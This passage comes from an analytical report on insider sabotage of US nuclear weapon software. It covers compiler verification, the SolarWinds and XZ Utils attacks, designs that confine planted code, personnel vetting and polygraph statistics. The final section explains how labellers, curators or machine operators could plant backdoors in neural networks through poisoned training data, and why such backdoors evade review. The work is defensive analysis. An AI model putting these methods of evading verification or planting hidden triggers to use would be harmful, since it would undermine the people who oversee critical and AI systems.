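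A blind purchase also doesn't protect against an insider, who knows which copy his team uses and could replace it. The verifiers' separately obtained copy would expose the replacement, because the object code would no longer match. Together, the two measures guard against a saboteur on the development team and one at the supplier who targets a particular customer. A saboteur who altered every copy could still get past both.

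This may be a gap in the rules, depending on how much verifiers do beyond the minimum. Their functional tests check the compiler's work as well as the programmer's, but are unlikely to trigger sabotage that depends on a hidden condition. Comparing a small component's object code with its source would be a much stronger check, but the manual leaves that to the verifiers' judgement. Certifying a compiler as if it were weapon software would be very expensive, since compilers are large and a programme may depend on several.

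The rules for chips are stricter than those for ordinary object code. Verifiers must show that the file used to program a chip matches the engineers' design. For a custom-made chip, they must show that the finished product is logically equivalent to the design, in case someone added circuitry at the factory. The equivalent step for object code is the rebuild, which verifiers "should" do but are not required to. It is hard to justify the weaker rule.

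This leaves a narrow gap, and diverse double-compiling could close much of it. But the technique needs the compiler's source code, which many suppliers don't publish, and a weapon programme that asked for the code would reveal what the blind purchase was meant to hide. Wheeler proposes that a trusted organisation, such as a government agency, test many compilers and publish fingerprints of the ones that pass. A weapon programme could then check its copy without contacting the supplier. The rewrite of the manual would be an opportunity to add this check, since Segura reports that the Air Force's policy updates are meant to keep up with cyber requirements.

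### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

No one has published a test of these controls on a sabotaged weapon, but two attacks on ordinary software show what each control can do.

Intruders broke into the computers that SolarWinds, an American company, used to compile its network management product, Orion. The US government identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Their malicious software waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with an altered copy, and restored the original afterwards. The altered file was never in the repository. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a normal update from March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, exposed the attack in December 2020. The White House later said the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

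XZ Utils is a free data compression package that most Linux systems include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it and did useful work for more than two years. Other accounts, which were probably fake, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control, and Jia Tan became a trusted co-maintainer. In February 2024 he released a version with a back door that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. The hidden code was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files, but the script that activated it was only in the release archive, which most distributors use to build the software. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door in March because remote logins were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux distributions.

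| Control | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| Second person reviews each change in the repository | No, the repository was clean | Unlikely, because the activating script was not there |
| Non-repudiable record of changes | No, nobody recorded a change | It would have named an account, and nobody knows who was behind it |
| Rebuild from the repository on separate computers, then bit-for-bit comparison | Yes | Yes, because the activating script would have been missing |
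| Rebuild from the release archive | Not applicable | No, the rebuilt copy would have contained the back door too |
| Signatures and secure boot | No, the company signed the altered version | No, a maintainer made the release |
| Full review of all files, including build scripts and test data | No, the altered file was gone | Probably |

The rebuild would have caught the SolarWinds attack only if the verifiers had set up their own computers. If the company had given them a copy of its build server, the malicious software would have come with it. The US Air Force guards against this by letting the developer supply only the tools and data that verifiers need to duplicate its environment. SolarWinds later began to build its products in several separate environments and compare the results.

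The attack also shows a weakness of blind purchases, because the intruders altered the product for everyone and picked their targets afterwards. None of the thousands of customers exposed them for about nine months. In the invented example, if each altered copy had a one in 18,000 chance of being discovered, a saboteur could alter all 5,000 copies with only a 24% chance of being caught.

XZ Utils is closer to the insider problem, because the person who planted the back door had authorised access. The nuclear rules would have made this much harder to do. The US Air Force allows open-source code only if the developer has reviewed the source to the level that certification requires, and it expects all source code to be "intelligible and easily audited". The back door's compressed files, which had no readable source, and its deliberately confusing script should fail that standard. The Air Force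 manual also discourages dynamic linking, in which a program picks up shared code when it runs, and the back door relied on this to reach the remote login service. But the manual does not explicitly count scripts used only to build the software as source code, and a tired reviewer might skip them.

The US Air Force exempts some software from the review. Software that controls certain essential facility systems, such as those at storage sites, is exempt if it has been on sale or available under an ordinary open-source licence for at least five years, "possibly as different versions". The programme office only has to analyse whether the software is suitable. Orion and XZ Utils would both have passed the five-year test when they were compromised, so a long history is little evidence that the latest version is safe.

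### Reproducible builds in 2025 and 2026

Reproducible builds are ordinary software's equivalent of the verifiers' rebuild. They let anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions produce exactly the same file. A group of open-source projects has worked on them since the 2010s, and the SolarWinds and XZ Utils attacks made that work more urgent.

Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, reported significant progress on reproducible builds in the notes to version 13, released in August 2025. That version added a tool that shows users which of their installed packages an independent rebuild has confirmed. Fedora, also a Linux distribution, had about 90% of its packages building reproducibly in early 2025, and a proposal that spring set a target of 99%. Its definition is looser than the nuclear one because it ignores signatures and some descriptive data. In July 2025 Google introduced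 a service that rebuilds popular Python, JavaScript and Rust packages. The service also removes differences classed as harmless before comparing the files, and a saboteur might try to exploit that step.

At the start of 2026, neither Debian nor Fedora could rebuild everything it shipped and get an exact match. This should be easier for nuclear-critical software, because it is small, its developers keep the same tools for years, and the Air Force bars continuous delivery for it, so it doesn't change from week to week. There is no public information on whether any weapon programme gets an exact match each time it rebuilds its software. Rebuilding a neural network by retraining it is much harder than rebuilding conventional software.

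## Designs that limit what planted code could do

Code review, independent verification and configuration control are meant to find a planted function or keep it out. Designers can also assume that one got in, and build the weapon system so that planted code can't do much. A function meant to prearm a weapon needs the right signal, a route to the weapon, and any codes and consents the weapon requires. If the component that contains the function has none of these, the function can't prearm the weapon even if every check misses it.

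This approach, confinement, reduces the amount of code and the number of people that a programme has to trust. Unlike detection, it doesn't show whether the code is clean. In the invented team of 50 developers, the chance that at least one was malicious was 0.5%. If only five can change nuclear-critical code, the chance that one of those five is malicious falls to 0.05%. That is the best case, since a foreign service would try to get its recruit into the group of five.

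The U.S. Air Force had already taken this approach to whole weapon systems in its 1994 design criteria. The criteria aimed to prevent premature detonation by controlling the critical functions that lead up to it, and relied heavily on a few primary safety devices.

### Barriers outside the code

The US Air Force bars developers from storing the prearm signal in source code or configuration files in a directly usable form. The software may assemble the signal only when an operator acts. The Air Force's manual leaves the method to designers, but a textbook one is secret splitting. Designers combine the signal, say a long number, with a random number of the same length, store the result in the software, and put the random number in the control that the operator uses. The stored number alone fits every possible signal equally well, so reading the whole memory gives planted code no information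 about the real signal until someone uses the control.

After sending the prearm signal, the software must overwrite every copy in its memory so that no other component can find it later. It also must not repair a damaged signal, except by standard error correction, presumably because a repair routine would need information about the correct signal. These rules do little against a planted function in the component that assembles the signal, because that component handles the complete signal each time the operator acts. Verifiers therefore have to check that component for sabotage.

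The Air Force also requires two distinct human affirmations, which nobody could give by accident, before the software sends the final irreversible signal. These could be prearming and then releasing the weapon, or prearming it and entering an authorisation code, if the crew enters the code during the mission. One person can give both affirmations, so this is not a two-person rule. On aircraft with several crew members, only one at a time may control the weapon.

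A check like this restrains hostile code only if the code can't alter the check. A saboteur who can edit the component that counts the affirmations can make it skip the count, but one who can edit only other components can't defeat the check, as long as the counting component takes input only from the operator's controls. The strongest barriers are therefore outside the weapon system's software. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes coded locks inside warheads and a separate system that needs a coded input before an intercontinental missile can launch. A programmer who doesn't know the required code can't write it into a program. Even so, the department claims only that such locks "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts.

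Memory isolation keeps hostile code from overwriting other programs. Designers can run nuclear-critical code on its own single-core processor, or use an operating system that strictly divides memory between programs. Giving each program its own core on a shared chip is generally not enough, because the cores usually share memory. The hardware must also mark instructions as read-only and data as non-executable, so that a program can't rewrite its own instructions or run new ones stored as data.

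An operating system that divides memory becomes part of the barrier, and the rules for it are surprisingly lenient. Developers don't have to analyse its source code if it meets certain conditions, including at least five years on the market and regular fixes. The attacks on Orion and XZ Utils showed that a long track record is weak evidence of security. Separate processors avoid most of this dependence on the operating system but require extra hardware.

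Components that only relay encrypted signals, such as the converter that can't interpret a prearm signal, need less trust because they can't forge a message, though they can still fail to pass one on.

### A maintenance display that changes every fortnight

The US Air Force bars continuous delivery, the practice of releasing frequent small updates, for any software that needs an NSCCA or NSATE. Continuous delivery assumes that the developer's own tests are sufficient, whereas nuclear certification requires a separate organisation to check the work. The Air Force also refuses to certify nuclear-critical components one by one, because two components that are safe separately may be unsafe when they run on the same processor.

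Other software on the weapon system can have continuous delivery if the designers isolate it. For example, a hypothetical display might show maintenance crews the temperature and battery voltage of a missile's launch equipment, with developers releasing an update every two weeks. If each release needed an NSCCA, the verifiers would have to do 26 a year.

Under the Air Force's framework, the display runs on its own processor or in its own section of memory. The nuclear-critical software sends it status readings at regular intervals over a one-way link. The display can't request a reading, because the nuclear-critical software would have to process the request. A shared connection managed by a controller doesn't count as one-way, because a later change to the outside software could change how the connection behaves.

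Suppose a hostile developer adds code to the display's thirtieth update.

| What the hostile code tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Send a prearm signal | It fails, because the link carries nothing towards the nuclear-critical software |
| Read a critical signal that passes through shared equipment | It fails, because the signal is encrypted and the display has no key |
| Trigger a function that an accomplice planted in the nuclear-critical software | It fails, because the trigger never arrives |
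| Show the crew a false reading | It works |

The third row matters because a planted function that waits for a hidden condition needs some way to receive it. One-way flow blocks one of those ways, even if the verifiers missed the function.

The verification organisation reviews this design and the release process before the fortnightly updates begin. Automated regression tests then run on every release, and the programme may not shorten them to meet a deadline. The certifying office can still order a new NSCCA of the unchanged nuclear-critical software if enough changes build up around it.

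If a reading gets lost, the display can't request it again, so the sender has to repeat everything. The display's role must also stay limited, because if crews relied on it to decide whether a safing component worked, it would need an NSATE and could no longer have continuous delivery. A trained model that only reads status could take the display's place, and its errors would reach people in the same way.

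### Unauthorised launch analysis

The US military studies how someone could launch each of its nuclear weapon systems without permission, to find gaps in its barriers. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), chapter 6 of the manual DoD 3150.2-M, defines an unauthorised launch as deliberately launching or releasing, but not jettisoning, a nuclear missile or bomb before the execution of an emergency war order.

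The analysts examine the entire system, including support equipment, for human actions that could affect the safeguards in the design, so they can't assume that everyone will follow procedure. As with the surety standards, the aim is to minimise the chance, not to eliminate it. A separate analysis covers inadvertent launches, which result from accidents, faults and mistakes.

The 1996 chapter doesn't specify who might take these actions. The 2014 manual that replaced it includes malicious acts among the possible causes. The U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019) explicitly requires analysts to consider one or more agents, acting openly or in secret, with or without authorised access, which covers an insider with accomplices.

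In outline, an Air Force study works like this:

1. Analysts map the path that energy and information follow from authorisation to launch.
2. For each item on the path, they trace its life from one phase to the next and mark where and when someone could attack it.
3. They break each scenario down into single attacks on single components.
4. They rate each attack for technical feasibility and for the chance that the attacker could finish without anyone intervening.
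5. A follow-up programme estimates how much each possible fix would lower the risk and what it would cost.

The second step could cover the office where programmers write the code, although the instruction doesn't mention programmers. The Air Force concedes that removing a threat entirely is "rarely feasible or economically reasonable".

The companies that build or supply a system are barred from working on the contract to study it. But the study starts from a narrower analysis of individual components, which the development contractor is allowed to do itself. A saboteur on that contractor's staff could leave the weakness he intended to use out of that analysis.

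A finished report amounts to a guide to defeating the safeguards, so few people may read it. The Department of Defense releases raw data from past studies only by exception, to prevent misuse. In the U.S. Air Force, anyone who wants access must first sign a letter accepting a permanent ban from two-person teams that operate or maintain nuclear weapon systems. People may refuse without penalty. Wing commanders usually get only a summary of the risks.

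The ban doesn't cover writing weapon software, so this instruction alone wouldn't stop someone who has read how to defeat a missile's safeguards from joining the team that programs its successor. Extending the ban would keep some of the best-informed people off development teams, but they could still advise designers from outside. Secrecy has another drawback, because designers who have never seen an old report may repeat the weakness it describes.

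### What the barriers leave open

The definition of unauthorised launch excludes anything that happens after a valid order. A planted function could cause damage then, or act through the crew, without creating a forbidden signal.

**Blocking the safing command.** Isolation helps to stop a signal, but a safing command has to get through, and any component on its route could block it. The US Air Force treats software that could inhibit the command as nuclear-critical, so verifiers check it for sabotage. The software must give the command priority over all other messages and keep trying to send it after a failure, and a single human action must be enough to withdraw consent. But planted code could ignore these rules. A component that only relays the command gets an NSATE, which assumes good faith, even though the component could block the command without being able to read it.

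One design puts a small device between the main processor and the critical function. The processor regularly sends the device a "keep alive" message, and if the messages stop, the device switches the function off. A saboteur who stops the processor from sending messages therefore makes the weapon safe. The Air Force suggests this design but doesn't require it, and it fails if hostile code keeps sending the messages while ignoring the crew's commands. Connecting the crew's switch directly to the device would solve that problem.

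**Corrupting the targeting data.** The Air Force requires the software to prevent arming if an error or reset damages the record of where the target or the weapon is. A system can also combine two navigation sources that work on different principles, such as radar and inertial sensors, so that sabotaging one of them isn't enough. The software that combines them will most likely need an NSCCA, but components that carry targeting data through the aircraft or missile get an NSATE.

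A cryptographic check from the point of entry to the weapon would expose any change made to the data after an operator enters them, but it would not catch data that were already wrong. Aircraft mission planning software needs no nuclear safety certification, so the defence there is an operator noticing that coordinates look wrong.

Consent is a safeguard only if the crew knows what it is consenting to, so planted code could defeat it by misleading the crew. The Air Force requires a display, or a fixed part of one, to always show the weapon's status, and warnings to stay on until a person acknowledges them. A button's label may appear only when the button works, and a single control must not change from one nuclear command to another between presses. These are sensible rules against confusion, but they do very little against planted code in the display, because they depend on that code to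 follow them.

The most serious remaining problem is that the two affirmations can depend on the same screen, so one false reading could produce both. A second crew member who looks at that screen adds little protection. A simple indicator wired directly to the weapon would provide an independent source, but the manual doesn't require one. Even with such an indicator, a crew could still be misled by false information about the world outside the weapon system.

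### Simple hardware or proven software

Some engineers would rather remove software from critical functions than limit what it can do. Leveson (2019) argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that nuclear command systems should use hardware wherever it gives more assurance, and should not use AI at all. She credits simple mechanical devices with preventing accidental nuclear detonations in the bomber crashes at Palomares and Thule.

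That record concerns accidents, since nobody was trying to defeat the devices. But the argument also applies quite well to sabotage, because a two-position mechanical switch has no memory to store a hidden condition, and an inspector can take it apart.

In *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear*, Epifanovskaya (2022), a former engineer in the US nuclear weapons complex, explains why the weapons went digital anyway. Aircraft such as the B-2 and B-21 exchange digital messages with the weapons they carry. Engineers can also correct a program in a few lines, while replacing a custom chip can take months. Modern chips face many of the same threats as software because engineers design them in code. The Air Force prefers chips that can be programmed only once.

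Epifanovskaya would keep the software and prove that it is correct. Formal methods describe a program and its requirements mathematically so that a computer can check whether the program always meets them. In the bill-paying program, the requirement would be that the program pays a bill only if both clerks have signed. Proof removes the main weakness of functional testing because a model checker searches every state of a mathematical model of the program. It would report bill 70417 as a violation even if the programmer had merged the fraud into a single condition, as in the version that passed the coverage test.

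Epifanovskaya cites a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that used formal methods to protect vehicles from hackers. In a 2015 trial, professional attackers had six weeks with an unmanned helicopter and control of one part of its computer, but they couldn't break out of that part and disrupt the flight. The trial is good evidence that proof and isolation work well together, but the attackers were outsiders, and an insider might have helped build the barrier.

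Proof cannot rule out all sabotage. It covers only the requirements that someone wrote down, so a proof about prearm signals does not cover safing commands. If it covers the source code, an altered compiler can still add instructions afterwards. Leveson's work also suggests that components can each meet their requirements and still cause an accident together. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander's legs sent a brief false signal when they unfolded, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its instructions required, and shut down the engines too early, although a proof that each component met its requirements would have succeeded.

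Epifanovskaya also wants test weapons and real weapons to be nearly identical. The test versions that record the most data have altered wiring, and malicious code might recognise the change and stay dormant. Her example is WannaCry, a 2017 computer virus that stopped running when it detected signs of a test environment. Building the sensors into every weapon would remove that clue, but a test flight would still differ from a real mission in other ways.

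A proof also shifts trust to whoever writes the requirements. A saboteur who can't hide a condition in the code could leave the safing requirement out of the specification, and the proof would still succeed. Verifiers can prevent this by writing their own requirements, as they already do in an NSCCA. This would require people who understand both formal methods and nuclear weapons, and qualified verifiers are already scarce.

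## Vetting the people with access

Every control on the software still requires the programme to trust someone, such as the engineer who writes the requirements for a proof or the verifier who reads the prearm routine. The US government tries to choose those people carefully and keep watching them. It has three tools for this, each with a different purpose.

| | Security clearance | Reliability programme | Continuous monitoring |
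|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can we trust this person with secrets? | Is this person fit to work near nuclear weapons now? | Has anything changed since the last check? |
| Main evidence | An investigation of finances, foreign ties and criminal record | Health records, drug tests, an interview and daily observation | Automated searches of criminal and credit records, and logs of computer use |
| Who decides | Government adjudicators | A commander or senior site official | Security staff, who pass on alerts |
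| Main weakness | It ages between investigations | It depends on colleagues who notice and report | It misses anything that leaves no record |

A security clearance is required to join a reliability programme but does not replace one, because they address different risks. A cleared engineer who drinks heavily may keep every secret and still be a danger near a bomb, while a sober, steady colleague may be selling documents.

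### The Personnel Reliability Program

The armed forces use the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), whose rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022). The rules apply to specified duties with nuclear weapons, the nuclear material inside them, and the systems that command them.

Whether a job falls under the Personnel Reliability Program depends mostly on access and technical knowledge. Pilots, missile crews and maintenance technicians who could cause an unauthorised launch hold "critical" positions. A crane operator who moves weapons without knowing how they work holds a "controlled" position. Clerks and cooks without access need no certification. Critical positions require a Top Secret clearance and controlled ones a Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)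 Explained* (2025). Members must also be US citizens and be reinvestigated every five years, according to The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, an online copy of the parent policy.

A certifying official, normally in the candidate's own chain of command, decides whether to certify them. The official checks the candidate's clearance, reads their personnel file and interviews them, and medical staff screen their health records. Certified people must then report anything about themselves or each other that might affect reliability. The official must observe them often and may look into their medical, police and credit records. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds a drug test every calendar year for certified military personnel. The document's stated purpose was to simplify the process so that officials could decide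 more efficiently.

The official weighs nine factors, most of which concern personal troubles such as debt, crime, alcohol, drugs and mental illness. The factor closest to planting a function in software is misuse of computer systems, which includes unauthorised changes to information. But the official can weigh such a change only after someone has noticed it.

If the certifying official has doubts about a person, he can suspend them for up to three months without starting removal, and he can extend the suspension in three-month steps to a year. Removal, called decertification, takes longer. The official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews the case. Decertification is mandatory for some findings, including drug dealing, a revoked clearance, or any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks. It is also mandatory when the certifying official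 has a "loss of confidence" in the person, so he can act on evidence that would not support a criminal conviction.

### The Human Reliability Program

The Department of Energy created its own version, the Human Reliability Program (HRP), in 2004 by merging two older programmes. Its rules, in Title 10, Part 712 of the Code of Federal Regulations, apply to contractors as well as federal staff.

HRP covers anyone who works with, protects or transports nuclear explosives or selected components, or who has access to large quantities of weapon-grade material. It also covers people who know the weaknesses of the systems that protect these things in transit. Each member needs a Q clearance, the department's highest.

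Every member repeats the whole process each year, with a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review. Members also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. People with nuclear explosive duties may not drink in the eight hours before a scheduled shift. HRP's rule on past hallucinogen use is more lenient than PRP's, because it does not disqualify someone who took a hallucinogen more than five years ago and has had no flashbacks. But officials must resolve any doubt about eligibility against the individual.

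The senior federal manager at a site, or a deputy, can remove someone temporarily. If the department then revokes the certification, the employee can contest this at a hearing, and an Under Secretary makes the final decision. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) clarified the procedure and burden of proof for these hearings.

The department changed Part 712 again in the two weeks before 10 July 2026. The sections on who needs certification have no amendment note later than June 2023, so the change was probably to other sections. On 10 August, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for HRP certification* still began with the Q clearance.

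### Do the rules cover programmers?

Nothing in the public rules clearly requires the programmers of nuclear-critical software to join a reliability programme.

The Department of Defense's examples of PRP positions include no programmers or software verifiers. The nearest entry covers designated people in nuclear command and control, including those who prepare authentication codes or targeting materials and others who could harm equipment whose failure might nearly disable the whole system. The word "coding" in this entry appears to mean making secret codes rather than software. Someone who writes software for such equipment might qualify, but a programmer working on a bomber's prearm routine fits the description less well.

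Other entries describe what a hostile programmer could do, but they apply to other people. One covers people "who could cause damage, unauthorized activities, or unauthorized launch activities", but only if they belong to a weapon's delivery unit or maintain its delivery system. The PRP probably covers the technician who loads a new program into a missile but may not cover the person who wrote the program.

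The examples are not a complete list, so a service could designate programming jobs as PRP positions, but several rules discourage this. Officials must keep the number of positions to a minimum, and the services may not add their own requirements to the programme. Contractors, who often write the software, may fill these positions only if the head of the service or agency decides they are needed, according to the Department of Defense.

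The Energy Department's rules give sites more discretion. A site can nominate any job that could seriously affect national security or cause "unacceptable damage", a term that includes a nuclear detonation. A programmer of warhead software might well qualify. But the site must first consider whether other controls would make enrolment unnecessary, and use them if practicable. A manager could reasonably argue that independent verification is such a control.

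The US Air Force manual on nuclear software names no clearance level for the people who write the code or the people who check it for sabotage, and it doesn't mention a reliability programme for either group. Its special measures against sabotage of an NSCCA may include background investigations and clearances, as they did in the 1990s, but the manual doesn't specify the measures.

In practice most programmers must hold clearances, because much of what they handle is classified. The gap in their vetting is therefore in the reliability programmes, and it is defensible. A suicidal missile officer can do harm within minutes, before anyone can review his actions, whereas a programmer's change has to pass a reviewer, a verification organisation and the certifying office. Programmers' daily fitness also matters less because testing will probably catch mistakes they make when tired.

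A programmer's change can reach every missile in the force and stay there for decades, while a technician can tamper with only one weapon at a time. So it seems odd to certify the person who guards a vault but not the person who wrote the software stored in it. The most useful safeguards that programmers lack are probably a duty to report worrying behaviour and an official who can suspend them on thin evidence.

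Enrolling them would not be simple, because PRP depends on frequent observation by a commander, and a contractor's programmer may never meet one. For people outside routine observation, the Department of Defense requires a tailored plan, with measures such as extra interviews and credit checks, and approval at the level of a one-star general.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Both programmes use the polygraph for some posts. The Department of Defense randomly tests people in designated command-and-control jobs, and the Energy Department may test people in positions it selects for counterintelligence reasons.

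The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined polygraph testing in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. An index of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. An examiner still has to decide how deceptive a result must look for the person to fail, and the council calculated the outcomes for two possible cutoffs.

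| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | about 1 in 20 |

The strict threshold gives investigators 1,606 suspects, only eight of them guilty. The lenient one gives them 41 suspects but lets eight spies keep their jobs. A loyal employee has only a 16% chance of failing the strict test, but spies are rare and there are 9,990 loyal employees, so the loyal employees who fail far outnumber the spies who do.

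Passing the test is also weak evidence of loyalty. A spy passes the strict test 20% of the time and a loyal employee 84%. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that an employee is a spy by about 0.24 (20/84), which lowers them from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200. That improvement is real but modest for a test that wrongly flags 1,598 loyal employees. Passing the lenient test lowers the odds only to about 1 in 1,250.

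In the hypothetical team of 50 developers, the strict test would fail about eight honest people. A programme already short of qualified verifiers would struggle if it lost them, or even if it took them off the work during an investigation.

These figures probably overstate the polygraph's accuracy. The council thought real screening was unlikely to reach 0.90, because most studies had asked people about a specific event instead of searching for unknown offences. It also warned that spies might learn to beat the test. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph examinations while selling secrets to Moscow.

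Defenders reply that nobody should lose a job over a polygraph alone. A failed test can lead to further questions, and some people confess to things they would otherwise have hidden. The council accepted that the test might deter spies and draw out admissions, but found little good evidence of how often it does. It concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees. The same arithmetic applies to any warning sign that is much more common than sabotage, such as debt or unusual computer use.

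### What vetting has caught and missed

Each service reports its PRP decertifications to the Department of Defense every year, counting contractors separately, but the department does not appear to publish recent totals. Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford, collected older totals in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991). In the late 1970s the military decertified about 5,000 people a year, more than 4% of those enrolled. By the late 1980s the rate was about 3%, and fewer people were enrolled. Drug abuse was one of the most common reasons.

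These numbers show that the programme removed many people who should not have been near a nuclear weapon, but not how many of them would have caused harm. They also provide almost no information about saboteurs, who would take care to avoid this kind of trouble.

The screening missed even some drug use. In 2016 a careless social media post led the Air Force to discover that airmen who helped guard Minuteman III missiles at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming had been taking LSD off duty. The armed forces had stopped routinely testing for LSD years earlier. The Air Force disciplined 14 of the airmen.

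Jonathan Toebbe's case is closer to a programmer's, because he was a cleared engineer with a desk job. He worked on reactors for US Navy submarines, and in 2020 he offered secret design data to a foreign government. He wrote that he had gathered it over several years and smuggled it past security checkpoints a few pages at a time. That government passed his letter to the FBI, whose agents posed as buyers and collected a memory card he had hidden in a peanut butter sandwich. They arrested him and his wife, who had acted as lookout, in October 2021, and a court later sentenced both to about 20 years in prison.

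Public accounts mention Toebbe's clearance but no reliability programme, so his case is evidence about clearances rather than reliability programmes. He copied documents and changed nothing, so it isn't evidence of planted code. It shows that a cleared engineer can act against his employer for years without his colleagues or the vetting system noticing. He might have continued if the foreign government had been interested.

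The closest example of sabotage comes from a civilian plant. In August 2014, someone at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor drained the turbine's lubricating oil, which wrecked the turbine and kept the reactor shut for months. Investigators concluded that an insider had done it but never publicly identified the culprit. They also learned that a technician had left in 2012 to fight in Syria. He left before the sabotage, and nothing public connects him to it. He had passed a background check in 2009, which may have been accurate at the time.

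### Distress, ideology and coercion

Vetting works best against people in trouble. Most of the insiders in the CERT study wanted revenge, and such anger often shows before the sabotage. HRP supervisors must report hostility towards colleagues, unusual stress and recurring money problems. A programmer who knows that a colleague may report him has a reason to hold back, and some people with something to hide never apply, but nobody can count how many people are deterred in either way.

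Catching distress early depends on people admitting to it, and someone who expects to lose his job for seeing a psychiatrist may avoid one. The Department of Defense tries to reduce this fear by letting an official suspend a person without starting removal. If a victim of sexual assault asks for confidentiality, for example, the doctor can recommend a suspension without giving the reason. Staff may not trust these protections, and a certifying official's loss of confidence in someone is still enough to end that person's nuclear career.

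The argument against relying on vetting is that it finds little on the most dangerous insiders. A committed ideologue may be solvent, sober, punctual and well liked. PRP rules call for "allegiance to the United States", but officials have to infer this from records and an interview. If a foreign intelligence service recruits a developer soon after his investigation closes, the next full one may be more than four years away, and automated record checks will not show a friendship or a change of belief. Coercion is even harder to predict. Officials look for secrets that expose a person to blackmail, but thieves coerced the managers of the Northern Bank by taking their families hostage, which required no such secrets.

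Vetting is still useful. If it halved the chance that a developer is malicious, the invented team's risk from one person acting alone would fall from 0.5% to 0.25%. But the people who write, review and verify a change have probably all passed through the same clearance system, so a type of person it misses could end up in all three jobs. A programme therefore can't count on vetting to make up for careless review.

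Suspension also works less well for programmers than for technicians. Suspending a technician largely ends the danger, because he can no longer touch the weapon, but a programmer's code stays in the weapon after he loses his clearance. The configuration management system could list every change he made, but the US Air Force manual doesn't require anyone to look at them again.

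## How a function can be planted through training

A team can reread every line of code that a suspended programmer wrote. If it suspends a labeller, the person who marks what each example in a neural network's training data shows, it can list his labels but not the effects they had on the model.

### Why there is no line to point at

A hypothetical network marks missile launchers in satellite photographs. Its finished weights are the random starting values *w*₀ minus the corrections from all *T* training steps:

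*w* = *w*₀ − *η* (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_T),

where *g* at each step is the slope of the loss and *η* is the step size. If step 4,000 used a photograph with a false label, the direct effect is one term among perhaps a million. The false label also altered every later term, because each slope depends on the weights at that moment. Nobody can undo the damage by subtracting one number.

The training program can therefore be short, readable and free of malicious code while the finished network contains a planted function. The same weights carry that function and recognise launchers, so a reviewer has no separate part to find. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either, because an ordinary network uses all its weights for every photograph, so a single test gives full coverage.

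A curator can delete the false labels after training, but the behaviour will stay in the weights, much as the hidden instructions stayed in Thompson's compiler after he removed them from its source code.

### Who can change a model

Developers of large language models usually train them in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The reward can come from a program or from the judgements of people who compare answers. An image recogniser may need only labelled photographs, though its makers often start from a network that someone else trained.

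| Role | What this person can change | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Which photographs or documents enter the collection | Source records, if the team keeps them |
| Labeller | The description attached to each example | The label and the account that entered it, usually without a reason |
| Curator | Which examples stay, and in what proportions | Filtering scripts and dataset versions; discarded examples only if someone kept them |
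| Reward designer or rater | Which behaviour training strengthens | Reward code, written guidelines, individual ratings |
| Fine-tuner | The last examples the model learns from, and how strongly it learns from them | The examples, the settings, and the weights before and after |
| Operator of the training machines | The program and data that the machines load, and the finished weights file | Logs, which the operator may control, and fingerprints of the files |
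| Supplier of a starting model or dataset | Any of the above, before the programme begins | Often only a file and a description |

Studies of these attacks assume different attackers, so their results apply to different rows. *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned images, assumes an attacker who can alter some photographs and labels but has no control over training, which fits a labeller or a collector. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) distinguishes an insider in an honest organisation, who must get past code review, data audits and tests before release, from an organisation that is malicious as a whole and runs those checks itself. A military programme that buys a finished model may face either, and can't easily tell which.

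*AI Integrity* (2026) describes a danger that the machine operator could pose by replacing the genuine weights with those of a poisoned model trained elsewhere. It recommends recording fingerprints of the weights, signing the copies saved during training, and checking their origin at each stage. These measures are a form of configuration control, which suits weights as well as object code. But they don't protect against poisoned data, because a model trained on false labels still has a valid fingerprint.

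*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that insiders already have the access needed to poison a training set, so they don't have to break in first, as an outsider would. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading AI developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

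### Military image recognition

As *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) explains, good labelled military data are scarce, so a team may have to train on public datasets or adapt an existing model, either of which may already contain a hidden trigger. The team's own sensor data may also contain one, and someone cleaning and labelling that data could mark the examples with the trigger as harmless.

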